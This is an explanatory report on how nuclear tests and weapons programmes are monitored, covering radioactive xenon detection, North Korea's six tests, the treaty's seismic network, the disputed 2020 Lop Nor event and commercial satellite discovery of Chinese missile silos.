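An underground nuclear explosion melts the rock around it. Broken rock then falls into the cavity and acts as a filter, so most of the radioactive particles stay underground. Noble gases such as xenon, krypton and argon rarely react, so they can rise through cracks that stop almost everything else.

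Xenon is the most useful of these gases for detecting nuclear tests from a distance. Krypton-85 has a half-life of almost 11 years, and plants that reprocess reactor fuel have released so much of it that a little more from a test would not stand out. Radioactive xenon decays within days or weeks, so any that a station detects must be recent.

If the pressure of the explosion opens a path to the surface, gas can escape at once, which engineers call a vent. It can also seep out slowly over weeks or months. *Predicting multiphase flow and tracer transport for an underground chemical explosive test*, published in 2026, explains how the weather drives these late seeps. Falling air pressure draws gas up through the cracks. When the pressure rises, it pushes the gas back down, but some has soaked into the rock and stays there until the pressure next falls. Much of the xenon decays on the way, so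 late seeps are more useful to inspectors at the site than to a monitoring station in another country.

The United States got much better at containing the radioactive gas from its nuclear tests. Of the 335 tests it carried out between August 1963 and the end of 1970, 101 accidentally released radioactivity. One of these, the 10 kt BANEBERRY test in December 1970, sent a large cloud over Nevada, and the Atomic Energy Commission then tightened its rules. Only 6 of the 388 later tests had accidental releases. Soviet tests leaked more often. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reports that instruments outside the test sites measured noble gases from about half of the Soviet tests.

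### A few hundred atoms

The test-ban treaty of 1996 provides for 80 stations that filter particles from the air, 40 of which are also to measure xenon. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna is building the network. Laboratories could measure radioactive xenon in 1996, but hardly any equipment could do it unattended in the field. Sweden, Russia and France each developed an automatic system. CTBTO's *Noble gas detection system reaches maturity* reports that the first xenon station formally joined the network in August 2010, at Charlottesville, Virginia.

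A station draws in air for 6 to 24 hours, depending on the system. It passes the air through a purifier containing charcoal, which separates the xenon, and then compresses the xenon into a small detector that counts its radioactive decays. When an atom of xenon-133 decays, it typically gives off an electron and a gamma ray at the same instant. Many systems therefore count a decay only when they detect both together, which excludes most radiation from other sources.

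Concentrations are usually given in millibecquerels per cubic metre (mBq/m³). One mBq/m³ means one decay per second in every thousand cubic metres of air. The treaty network's xenon stations must be able to detect concentrations that low. At that level, a cubic metre of air contains only about 650 atoms of xenon-133, and a sample of 40 cubic metres produces one decay every 25 seconds.

A 1 kt nuclear explosion doesn't make much xenon-133. *Nuclear explosion monitoring network design considerations* equates a release of 10¹⁴ becquerels (decays per second) with 1 per cent of the xenon-133 from an explosion of that size, so the total is about 1.5 grams.

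### Dating a release and tracing it back

Stations monitor four forms of xenon. The letter m marks an atom that still holds extra energy from its formation. The fractions in the table are calculated from the half-lives alone, so they leave out the xenon that decaying iodine adds in the first days.

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 14 days | Left after 55 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.1 hours | About 1 in 100 billion | None |
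| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | About 1/84 | About 1 in 36 million |
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | About 1/6 | About 1/1,450 |
| Xenon-131m | 11.8 days | About 1/2.3 | About 1/25 |

Because the isotopes decay at different rates, the ratio between two of them changes predictably over time. The ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-131m, for example, halves about every nine days. If analysts know the starting ratio, they can calculate how long ago the fission took place. The starting ratio is somewhat uncertain because radioactive iodine from the explosion keeps decaying into xenon underground, so the ratio depends on when the gas separated from the iodine.

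Xenon rarely shows whether a bomb used uranium or plutonium. The two fuels produce xenon isotopes in different ratios at first, but after two days most of the xenon has come from the decay of iodine, which both fuels produce in nearly the same proportions. One veteran of the American tests estimated that the difference is useful for an hour or two.

Analysts trace the gas to its source using a computer model of the winds. They can run it forwards from a suspected site to predict which stations the gas should reach and when, or backwards from a station to map where the gas could have come from. The result is usually a broad area, which they compare with the much more precise location from seismometers. Samples without xenon also help, because they rule out places from which the wind would have carried gas to the station. *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third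 DPRK nuclear test*, a study of North Korea's 2013 test, used 57 observations from four stations, including observations with no xenon.

### North Korea's six tests

North Korea's first test, on 9 October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton. The CTBTO had ten experimental xenon stations running at the time (eleven, according to an American physics newsletter), none of them nearby. Two weeks later, the station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, measured xenon-133 at the time the wind model predicted for its arrival.

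The signal was weak. Biegalski, in *Panel Discussion on the International Monitoring System of the Comprehensive Test-Ban Treaty*, gives a peak of 0.74 mBq/m³, against a detection limit of about 0.3. The Yellowknife station detected only one isotope, so analysts had no isotope ratio to help identify the source. They had to rule out other sources, above all the reactor at Chalk River in Canada, which made medical isotopes. Their case was stronger because others had sampled the air much closer to the test. American intelligence found radioactive debris in air collected two days after the explosion, and a Swedish team that flew its equipment to South Korea found xenon in every sample.

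The panel that Biegalski summarised calculated that, if the network had been finished, the station at Ussuriysk in Russia's far east would have recorded about 80 mBq/m³, more than a hundred times the Yellowknife reading.

North Korea tested again on 25 May 2009, with several times the yield. By then the CTBTO had more xenon stations in the region, but they detected no xenon from the test. CTBTO analysts modelled a 4 kt explosion that leaked immediately, and concluded that the stations would have detected the leak if even 0.1 per cent of the xenon had escaped, or about 6 milligrams of xenon-133. The calculation does not cover gas that seeped out weeks later, after most of it had decayed.

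The Congressional Research Service thought North Korea might have learned from its first test or from published American experience, or might have been lucky. The larger yield may also have helped, because rock squeezed outward by a strong explosion springs back and can close cracks. Without any xenon, nobody could strictly prove that the explosion was nuclear. Geoffrey Forden, a scientist at MIT, argued that North Korea could have faked it by setting off 2,500 tons of TNT, brought in over two months by about four lorries a day. The seismologist Paul Richards accepted that this was technically possible but thought it highly implausible, since all the explosive would have had to go off at once and somebody would probably have noticed the preparations. Richards's argument is much stronger, but a government that wanted to avoid taking sides could have cited Forden's.

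After the third test, on 12 February 2013, monitoring stations at first detected no radioactive gas from it, as in 2009. Then in April the station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, detected both xenon-133 and xenon-131m, and the station at Ussuriysk in Russia measured lower levels. CTBTO (2013) reported that the ratio of the two isotopes was consistent with fission more than 50 days earlier, and the test had taken place 55 days earlier. Wind modelling showed that the gas could have come from the test site. The organisation was still checking whether a reactor could have produced the same mixture.

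After 55 days, only about 1/1,450 of the original xenon-133 remained, compared with 1/25 of the xenon-131m, so the ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-131m had fallen by a factor of about 58. If the wind dilutes two releases equally, the one on day 55 must contain about 230 times as large a share of the original xenon-133 as the one on day 14 to produce the same reading at a station. In 2010 the Congressional Research Service had estimated that xenon-133 could be detected at long range for only about three weeks. The gas from the 2013 test must have stayed underground for most of the 55 days and then come out in quantity. The CTBTO noted that human activity at a test site can release trapped gas. That would explain the delay, but nobody outside North Korea has confirmed that it happened.

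North Korea tested again on 6 January 2016, 9 September 2016 and 3 September 2017. The last test was its largest. CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* reports xenon detections for the 2006 and 2013 tests, but describes these three only by their seismic signals. By that account, the treaty network's xenon stations confirmed two of the six tests. Most of the failures came after the network had grown, because even a denser network cannot detect gas that stays underground.

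### Xenon from medicine

Hospitals use radioactive isotopes in more than 30 million diagnostic procedures a year. To make the most common isotope, a plant briefly irradiates uranium and then dissolves it, which releases xenon. Hoffman and Berg (2018), in *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution to the global xenon background*, identify these plants as the main source of radioactive xenon in the world's air. Power and research reactors add more.

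*A Method for Identification and Assessment of Radioxenon Plumes* (2021) puts a power reactor's xenon-133 releases at 10⁷ to 10¹¹ becquerels a day, mostly in a steady flow. Some isotope plants have released 10¹⁵ becquerels within hours, equal to a tenth of the xenon-133 from a 1 kt explosion. *The influence of radiopharmaceutical isotope production on the global radioxenon background* (2009) reports that stations in regions with nuclear facilities routinely record a few mBq/m³ and occasionally a few hundred. The Yellowknife reading of 0.74 mBq/m³ would not have stood out in those regions.

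Xenon from a power reactor is fairly easy to recognise, because the fuel stays inside for years and the long-lived isotopes build up. An isotope plant processes its uranium soon after a short irradiation, so its xenon can look like a bomb's. *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* (2020) notes that the ratios can be indistinguishable. But Kalinowski's *New insights into isotopic activity ratios of discharges from nuclear facilities*, presented at a CTBTO conference in September 2025, reported that real discharges from these plants differ from an explosion's xenon whenever they contain xenon-131m, contrary to what simulations had predicted. This difference would help a good deal in telling the two apart, but only when a station can measure more than xenon-133 in a sample.

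One remedy is for medical isotope plants to release less radioxenon. In *Maximum Reasonable Radioxenon Releases from Medical Isotope Production Facilities* (2013), Bowyer, Kephart and colleagues proposed a ceiling of 5 × 10⁹ becquerels a day for each plant, which they thought large producers could achieve. At that rate, a plant would take more than 500 years to release as much as a single burst of 10¹⁵ becquerels. In *Application of silver-exchanged zeolite for radioxenon mitigation* (2022), Gueibe, Rutten and colleagues studied a silver-containing mineral that could trap xenon before it leaves the plant.

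Plants can also report what they release, so that analysts can predict the effect on each station's readings and subtract it. Metz, Bowyer and colleagues describe an experiment called STAX, with monitors on two exhaust stacks at isotope plants and a shared database for the readings. Such reporting depends on the plants' cooperation, and a plant gains little from it except the goodwill of the people who monitor tests.

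Another gas, argon-37, might avoid the problem. It forms when neutrons from an explosion hit calcium in the rock, and its half-life is 35 days, so about a third would be left after 55 days. Roland Purtschert, a physicist at the University of Bern, told the Congressional Research Service that argon-37 has virtually no civilian sources and that automatic detectors were feasible. But researchers have since begun to study how much of it power reactors emit. The treaty's stations do not measure argon-37, and for now it is mainly a tool for on-site inspectors.

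### The newest detectors

The best new systems are about twice as sensitive as those of 2006. The manufacturer's brochure *SPALAX NG* (Cegelec Defense, 2023) claims a threshold of 0.2 mBq/m³ in eight hours. Seifert's poster from the 2025 conference, *Exploring bounding parameters for modeling subsurface transport of radioxenon*, gives 0.15 mBq/m³ for the American system Xenon International. The Swedish SAUNA III takes a 40-cubic-metre sample every six hours. Karlsson, a representative of its maker, reported in 2025 that the CTBTO had accepted the system and put it to use.

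Greater sensitivity alone improves detection only modestly. *Projected Network Performance for Next-Generation Xenon Monitoring Systems* (Eslinger and Miley, 2022) simulated thousands of releases around the world. When 3 per cent of the xenon-133 from a 1 kt explosion escaped, a network of 39 stations had a 60 per cent chance of detecting it with older equipment and a 70 per cent chance with new equipment.

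More stations make a bigger difference. For an average of two stations to detect a release, about 10 per cent of the xenon from a 1 kt explosion must escape if there are 39 stations, but only 1 per cent if there are 79. Once the treaty is in force, its members can consider expanding the network to 80 xenon stations. By 2023 the CTBTO had 31.

The new systems' main advantage is that they give analysts more data. Eslinger, Miley and colleagues (2022), in *Projected Network Performance for Multiple Isotopes using Next-Generation Xenon Monitoring Systems*, expect that about twice as many samples will contain xenon from a given release, and that in some scenarios there will be about a 50 per cent chance of finding a second isotope. A second isotope lets analysts date the release and helps them rule out a medical isotope producer as the source.

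Background xenon from civilian sources still limits what any detector can do. In *Impact of Industrial Nuclear Emissions on Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, Miley and Eslinger (2023) found that the network as a whole covers the world better than its designers expected, even with this background. But in some places the background is strong enough that it "vastly reduces the value of individual stations".

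### How often a test would go unconfirmed

If no gas escapes, air sampling will miss a test. The National Research Council judged that xenon might be detectable outside the site in at least half of tests near 1 kt or larger, even those by experienced testers. By that estimate, up to half of such tests would release no xenon detectable outside the site.

The estimate may be optimistic. It assumes that stations can detect 0.1 mBq/m³, a lower concentration than the figures for the newest systems. It also rests on the whole American and Soviet testing record, including the 1960s, when leaks were common. If a country contained its tests as well as the United States did after 1970, when under 2 per cent had accidental releases, xenon would seldom reveal them. But the instruments of that time could have missed small leaks, and the 2 per cent excludes deliberate releases, such as those made when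 crews drilled into the cavity for samples.

Gas that escapes must also reach a station. Suppose half of all 1 kt tests release 3 per cent of their xenon and the other half release none. With 39 stations and new equipment, the network would detect xenon from about 35 per cent of the tests. North Korea's record of two detections in six tests is close to that, although six tests are too few to confirm it. If each test were independent, a country that tested five times would have about an 88 per cent chance of being detected at least once (1 − 0.65⁵). In practice, its engineers would probably learn from any leak, so the tests would not be independent.

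Seismometers detected all six North Korean tests within hours, so an explosion can be detected even if its xenon is missed. Without the xenon, though, other governments lack physical proof that the explosion was nuclear. Inspectors at the site could look for that proof in gas from the soil or by drilling into the cavity, but the treaty gives them no right to go there until it enters into force.

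## Seismic monitoring under the comprehensive test ban, 1996–2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans nuclear explosions of any size. It provides for a worldwide sensor network, the International Monitoring System, and for on-site inspections of suspicious events. The CTBTO has built most of the network, but no government can request an inspection because the treaty has never entered into force.

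### Thirty facilities and nine ratifications short

The complete network will have 337 facilities. Auer and Prior (2014), in *A new era of nuclear test verification*, give the breakdown.

| Part of the network | Facilities | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | 170 | 50 primary stations detect events; 120 auxiliary ones help to locate them |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Record very low-frequency sound in the air |
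| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Record sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Collect radioactive particles, and at half of them xenon |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | Recheck samples from the stations |

The network has about as many seismic stations as the 160 to 170 land stations that the Geneva experts proposed in 1958. Most of its stations run automatically, and about 90 per cent send their data to Vienna within 30 seconds. Computers there combine the signals into a list of events, which analysts correct. Their daily bulletin typically lists more than 100 events.

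By February 2026 the organisation had certified 307 of the 337 facilities, according to CTBTO (2026). CTBTO had counted 300 in December 2019, so only seven were added in just over six years. At that pace, the last 30 would take about 26 more years.

The treaty enters into force only after ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors during the negotiations. Nine of these ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) counts 188 signatures and reports that progress on the missing ratifications has "ground to a halt". Inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, so any one of the nine states can block them for all the others.

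### Closer stations and fainter signals

For decades, Western seismologists had to study Soviet and Chinese tests mostly through waves that had travelled thousands of kilometres through the deep Earth and lost much of their high-frequency content on the way. "Regional" waves, which travel through the crust and the top of the mantle to stations within roughly 2,000 kilometres, keep more of it. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, notes that the finished network should have at least three primary stations within about 2,200 kilometres of any point on the continents.

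High frequencies help analysts tell small explosions from small earthquakes. An explosion mostly produces compressional waves, while the slipping rock in an earthquake produces strong shear waves, so analysts compare the strength of the two. This method uses much more of the signal than the first-motion test of 1958 did. Like that test, though, it can fail at a single station, which may lie in a direction where the earthquake's shear waves are faint. Using several stations in different directions largely removes the problem.

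Many stations are arrays of sensors spread over a few kilometres or more. Adding the recordings strengthens a signal that crosses the whole array relative to the noise, which differs from sensor to sensor. The gain grows with the square root of the number of sensors, so 16 sensors can in theory detect a signal four times weaker than one sensor can, though the gain is somewhat smaller in practice.

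Lynn Sykes, an American seismologist, measured progress in seismic monitoring by the magnitude of "problem events", which analysts had struggled to classify. These ranged from 4.3 to 5.6 in the early 1970s and from 2.0 to 3.5 by 2002. Each whole step in magnitude means ground motion ten times as strong, so the events still causing arguments in 2002 produced ground motion more than 100 times weaker than those of the early 1970s.

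Since then, the largest gain has come from waveform cross-correlation. Two events in nearly the same place produce nearly the same pattern at a given station, because their waves pass through the same rock. A computer can slide the recording of an old event along new data and look for a match, even when the new signal is too faint to stand out. Kitov puts the improvement at about a factor of ten.

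The technique works only near a place with a suitable earlier event, and old test sites have many. *Lop Nor Revisited* (Waldhauser, Schaff and colleagues, 2004) used it to help pinpoint 19 Chinese tests from 1976 to 1996, 13 in vertical shafts and six in tunnels. Comparing new recordings with old ones also helps distinguish tests from earthquakes. In February 2022 an event of magnitude 4.8 occurred close to the same site, and *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that its waves looked more like those of past earthquakes than those of past tests.

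### How small an explosion can the network find?

| Situation | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|
| Treaty network, anywhere in the world | Identifies explosions of 500 tons of TNT or more |
| Treaty network's routine catalogue for western China and its surroundings | Complete down to magnitude 4.0 |
| A known test site, using recordings of old tests | Detects explosions of a few tons or less |

The first figure comes from the CTBTO and the second from Kitov. Liang (2026) reports the third in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. It is an estimate by two experts at an American weapons laboratory, who were writing about detection rather than identification.

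National networks can lower the threshold further where governments have put stations nearby. But every figure in the table applies only to explosions that the state has not tried to muffle, or "decouple". The best decoupling on record, in a salt dome, reduced an explosion's apparent yield by a factor of 70. The US National Academies expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock. A decoupled explosion that looked like 5 tons could therefore have been 100 to 200 tons in hard rock, or 350 tons in salt. A government planning such a test would not know in advance how much decoupling it would get, a problem the Academies called a difficult technical challenge.

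### North Korea's tests

The network was only about 60 per cent operational when it detected the first of North Korea's six tests. Auer and Prior give magnitudes for the first three. The yields below are rough calculations, assuming that a tenfold increase in yield adds about 0.75 to the magnitude. They are based on the two calibrations from the history of the Geneva talks, in which a 1 kt explosion has a magnitude of about 3.9 in Nevada and 4.45 at the main Soviet site.

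| Test | Magnitude | Seismic stations that detected it | Yield if the rock is like the Soviet site | Yield if it is like Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | 0.3 kt | 2 kt |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 59 | 1 kt | 6 kt |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 94 | 4 kt | 22 kt |

Yield estimates from the same magnitude differ by a factor of five, depending on the rock. The usual estimate of less than a kiloton for the 2006 test fits the Soviet calibration better, though the depth of the explosion also matters. Comparisons between tests at one site are more reliable because the rock hardly changes. By either column, the 2013 test was about 12 times as large as the 2006 test.

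More stations also made the locations more precise. Analysts located North Korea's 2006 test to within 20 kilometres, and its 2013 test to within an area of about 180 square kilometres. Member states had the first data on the 2013 test in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced it.

North Korea's January 2016 test resembled the one in 2013. According to the CTBTO, more than 100 monitoring facilities registered the last and largest test, in September 2017. The US Geological Survey gave it a magnitude of 6.3, which would imply a yield of nearly 300 kt on the Soviet calibration. Agencies measure magnitude slightly differently, and a reading 0.2 lower would almost halve the estimated yield.

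North Korea announced its tests, so they show how well the network detects explosions that nobody is hiding. The tests have also made the site harder to monitor. Phelan (2026), in *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines*, reports that scientists have catalogued 1,399 local earthquakes since the testing began, far more than the area had before. A small future signal from there could easily be another earthquake rather than a test.

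### Signals in a crowd

An earthquake can also hide an explosion that happens at about the same time, though a country planning a secret test cannot choose when an earthquake will occur. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, found in 2025 that a detector that works well on a quiet record becomes much less reliable when waves from an earthquake and an explosion arrive together. Cross-correlation has the same difficulty. Kitov notes that weak signals are very hard to find among the aftershocks of a large earthquake, because the background then consists of similar waves.

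Most small events go unlisted because too few stations record them clearly. When analysts reviewed lists produced by cross-correlation, they found 50 to 70 per cent more events than the official bulletin contained, all of which met the bulletin's rules.

Kitov applied the method to three days in June 2020, in a region of western China about as large as France. He found 30 events, while the official bulletin listed one. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time, which he took as a hint that most came from open-pit mining and other industry. If those days were typical, the region has more than 3,500 such events a year. Lowering the threshold therefore brings back the problem that defeated the negotiators of 1963, thousands of unexplained events, but with events that were too small to notice then.

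### 22 June 2020

Kitov chose those three days because of an accusation Thomas DiNanno made at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026, a day after New START expired. DiNanno said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it, and that it was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test ban.

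The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test on that date, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared satellite pictures of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. This is weak evidence that no test took place, since the site is large and a test deep in an existing tunnel might leave no visible trace. They also found a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away on the day of the alleged test. Its time matches the one event in the official bulletin, and neither they nor Kitov thinks it was the alleged test.

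On 17 February the State Department official Christopher Yeaw said the event took place at 9:18 Greenwich time and had a magnitude of 2.75. According to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026), station PS23 in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres away, recorded it. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion".

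The CTBTO then confirmed that it had recorded "two very small seismic events" at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below 500 tons, and it could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. Its two statements are compatible, because a signal can be detected but too weak to classify, but anyone who had read only the first would have thought there was no signal.

The Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR also found the signal. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But the signal was weak and NORSAR had good data from only one station, so an earthquake could have produced the same pattern. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

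China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno mentioned this in his speech just before accusing China. No other government had confirmed the accusation when PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) appeared, also on 17 February.

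### One event or two

Yeaw's "singular explosion" is hard to reconcile with two events. Stone (2026) explains in the *Science* article *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* that two jolts close together can come from an explosion and the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. In comments quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, the seismologist Steven Gibbons pointed out that a recording labelled as the explosion shows a signal about ten seconds before the one that had been lined up with earthquakes for comparison. A collapse has to follow its explosion, so if the later signal was the explosion, the earlier one must have had some other cause.

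The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart. That distance would also rule out a collapse, but the coordinates may be inaccurate because the signals were so faint.

Even if one of the events was an explosion, it could have been a mining blast rather than a nuclear test. Mining blasts also produce strong compressional waves, and the event happened during the hours when most of Kitov's presumed industrial events took place. Kitov did not single out any of his 30 events as a likely test, and analysts have not yet reviewed them by hand.

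Published yield estimates vary widely. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Ben Dando of NORSAR said that an ordinary explosion of this magnitude would yield perhaps tens of tons of TNT, but that with decoupling it could have been hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. The calibrations used above for North Korea give 5 to 30 tons without decoupling, although this event is well below the sizes the formula was made for. Multiplying by the hard-rock decoupling factor of 20 to 40 gives 100 tons to 1.2 kilotons.

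Sources disagree about whether that is the right factor. Rodgers and Bermudez say Lop Nur's salt lake makes the geology suitable for decoupling, but Liang points out that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock. Liang's point seems more relevant, since a salt lake on the surface does not mean there is thick salt under the test area.

The most important missing fact is how American analysts picked out this signal. Kitov found about ten small events a day across the region, so the chance that one of them falls in any particular minute is about 0.7 per cent. If an intelligence source named the minute, the signal strongly supports the claim. If the source named only the day, or if analysts searched years of recordings for anything near Lop Nur that looked like an explosion, they would probably have found something whether or not China had tested. The Alaskan recording of RAINIER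 raised the same problem in 1957.

Yeaw declined to say whether he had evidence beyond the seismic record. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the claim seriously, partly because it fits years of visible activity at the site. China also has an obvious motive, because it has carried out only 45 tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union, according to SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*. The American claim may be true, but officials stated it with far more certainty than the public evidence supports.

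It is also unclear why the accusation took more than five years. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) says machine learning has made it much easier to tell explosions from earthquakes, and guesses that this drew attention back to the old signal. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that analysts may have learned what to look for from American experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023.

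Those experiments have continued. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a tunnel in Nevada (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that the aim was to get better at detecting decoupled explosions of the kind the United States accuses China of carrying out. The Energy Department said the data would help it check its models and refine its detection software. The results may eventually make the 2020 signal easier to interpret, but there is still only one good recording of it.

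### What inspectors could have found

If the treaty had been in force in 2020, any member could have asked for an inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's council would have had to vote for it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council votes to stop it.

Inspectors arriving within a week or two could have looked for fresh tunnelling, set out seismometers to detect aftershocks, and tested soil gas for radioactive xenon and argon-37. With further approval, they could have drilled for debris. Earthquakes and mining blasts don't create fission products, so finding newly formed ones would have proved the accusation. If there had been a quarry at the site, a visit might have cleared China within days.

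An inspection that found nothing would have been less conclusive, because it could have missed the source. The treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart. The 2013 North Korean test would have fitted easily within those limits. The CTBTO's two positions for June 2020 are too far apart for one inspection to cover both, and the true source may not have been at either.

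By the time the United States made its accusation, the most useful traces were gone. Almost 59 half-lives of argon-37 had passed, so effectively none was left. Debris deep underground would last much longer, but inspectors would have to find the right place to drill and then show that the debris was not from earlier tests at Lop Nur. Some isotopes would still allow them to tell the difference. Ruthenium-106, for example, has a half-life of about a year, so roughly 2 per cent of it would remain from 2020 and almost none from 1996.

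Governments could arrange visits before the treaty enters into force. In 2005, civil-society experts suggested that the nuclear powers take steps at their test sites to show they were not cheating, but some states dismissed the idea as premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, proposed that the United States, Russia and China let each other bring radiation detectors to their "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a chain reaction. CTBTO (2019) published a statement that all signatories understand the ban to mean zero yield, so even an experiment that releases too little nuclear energy for seismometers to detect would break it. Hruby's proposal would address that gap in seismic monitoring.

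Rodgers and Bermudez also favour reciprocal visits to test sites. If the United States insists on testing, they suggest an agreement that permits very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, under open monitoring. A limit at that level would match what the network can identify, much as SALT I limited the launchers that satellites could count. The risk would be considerable, because the National Academies judged that tests between 100 tons and 1 kt could help a country improve its weapon designs.

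## Commercial satellites and lost inspection access, 1999–2026

For most of the Cold War, only the superpowers could photograph a missile base from space in any detail. On 24 September 1999 the American company Space Imaging launched IKONOS, the first commercial satellite with a ground resolution of about 1 metre. Its pictures were sharper than those from the last CORONA satellites, and anyone with a few thousand dollars could order them. Over the next 27 years, outsiders could see missile fields and nuclear sites more and more clearly in satellite pictures, but inspectors lost access to many of the buildings shown.

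### Sharper pictures

The best commercial satellites now resolve 0.2 to 0.3 metres, according to The Space Review, though 0.5 to 1 metre is more common. American spy satellites do better. In August 2019 President Trump posted a secret picture of a failed Iranian rocket launch on Twitter, and outside analysts worked out which satellite had probably taken it. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) puts the picture's resolution at 10 centimetres or better. The paper also reprints a 1996 American government table of the resolution that analysts need for different tasks.

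| Target | To notice it | To tell its general type | To identify it precisely | To describe its size and layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile site | 3 m | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m |
| Aircraft | 4.5 m | 1.5 m | 1 m | 0.15 m |
| Vehicle | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m | 0.06 m |
| Nuclear weapon components | 2.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.03 m |

According to this table, a good commercial picture is enough to identify a missile site and describe its layout. Describing a vehicle requires a resolution of 6 centimetres, which is close to the limit the atmosphere sets for any satellite. Describing weapon components requires 3 centimetres, which is beyond that limit, and crews rarely leave such components outdoors.

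### More frequent pictures

Planet Labs, a Californian company, sells daily images of the whole world. Most of its cameras resolve only 3 to 4 metres, so they can barely detect a missile site. But an analyst who notices something new can check earlier pictures to find when construction began, then order a sharper picture of the same spot. HEXAGON and GAMBIT had a similar division between wide searches and sharper pictures, but HEXAGON did not photograph the same place every day.

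Frequent coverage also helps to catch short events. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that crews need about 12 hours to load a Russian SS-18 missile into its silo. If loading starts at a random time, a satellite that passes once a day has a 50 per cent chance of passing overhead during the work. If cloud hides the ground half the time, the chance of a usable image falls to 25 per cent. Orbits are also predictable, so a government could try to load missiles between passes. It could not fit the work between passes if satellites came over every six hours and could take images at night and through cloud.

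Radar satellites send microwave pulses to the ground and record the strength and timing of the echoes. Comparing the timing in two radar images of the same place can reveal changes too slight for a camera to show, such as tyre tracks on soil. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, this method showed military vehicle tracks in fields near a Russian base at Yelnya. With a long series of images, analysts can measure ground movement of millimetres, including sinking caused by work underground. The IAEA uses such a series to look for undeclared activity at nuclear sites between other observations.

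Satellite pictures, however sharp or frequent, do not show what people are doing under a roof. They may also leave a building's purpose in doubt, as they did at Krasnoyarsk, and can miss the most important features of a weapon in plain view. The Space Review gives the example of the MiG-25, a Soviet interceptor that American planners feared could shoot down low-flying bombers. A very sharp satellite picture might have shown missiles under its wings, but not whether its radar could pick out a target against the ground. After a Soviet pilot flew a MiG-25 to Japan in 1976, the Americans learned that its radar could not do this.

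### Silos in the Chinese desert

In the summer of 2021, independent analysts found three fields of missile silos under construction in northern China. Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, found the first near Yumen, where they counted 119 construction sites. Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists announced a second field near Hami on 26 July. Rod Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, reported a third near Hanggin Banner on 12 August.

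The analysts knew what to look for because China had already built silos at its Jilantai training area, where crews covered each excavation with a large dome. They searched Planet's pictures of empty, flat country and found the same domes in a grid, about 3 kilometres apart. The domes hid the excavations but made the sites easier to recognise. Sharper pictures showed new roads, trenches that could carry cables, and what looked like launch-control centres.

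Some Chinese commentators suggested that the Yumen site was a wind farm. Wind farms also need roads and cables and can be laid out in a grid, but they do not need deep shafts. Morić and Korda calculate that digging an American Minuteman silo produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. At that rate, 119 silos would produce about 130,000 cubic metres.

After the second discovery, the US military command in charge of nuclear forces said the public had found what the command had been warning about all along. The Pentagon's annual report on China confirmed the three fields that November. Its 2023 edition said China had finished at least 300 silos in 2022 and had loaded missiles into some of them. China's government has not confirmed any of this.

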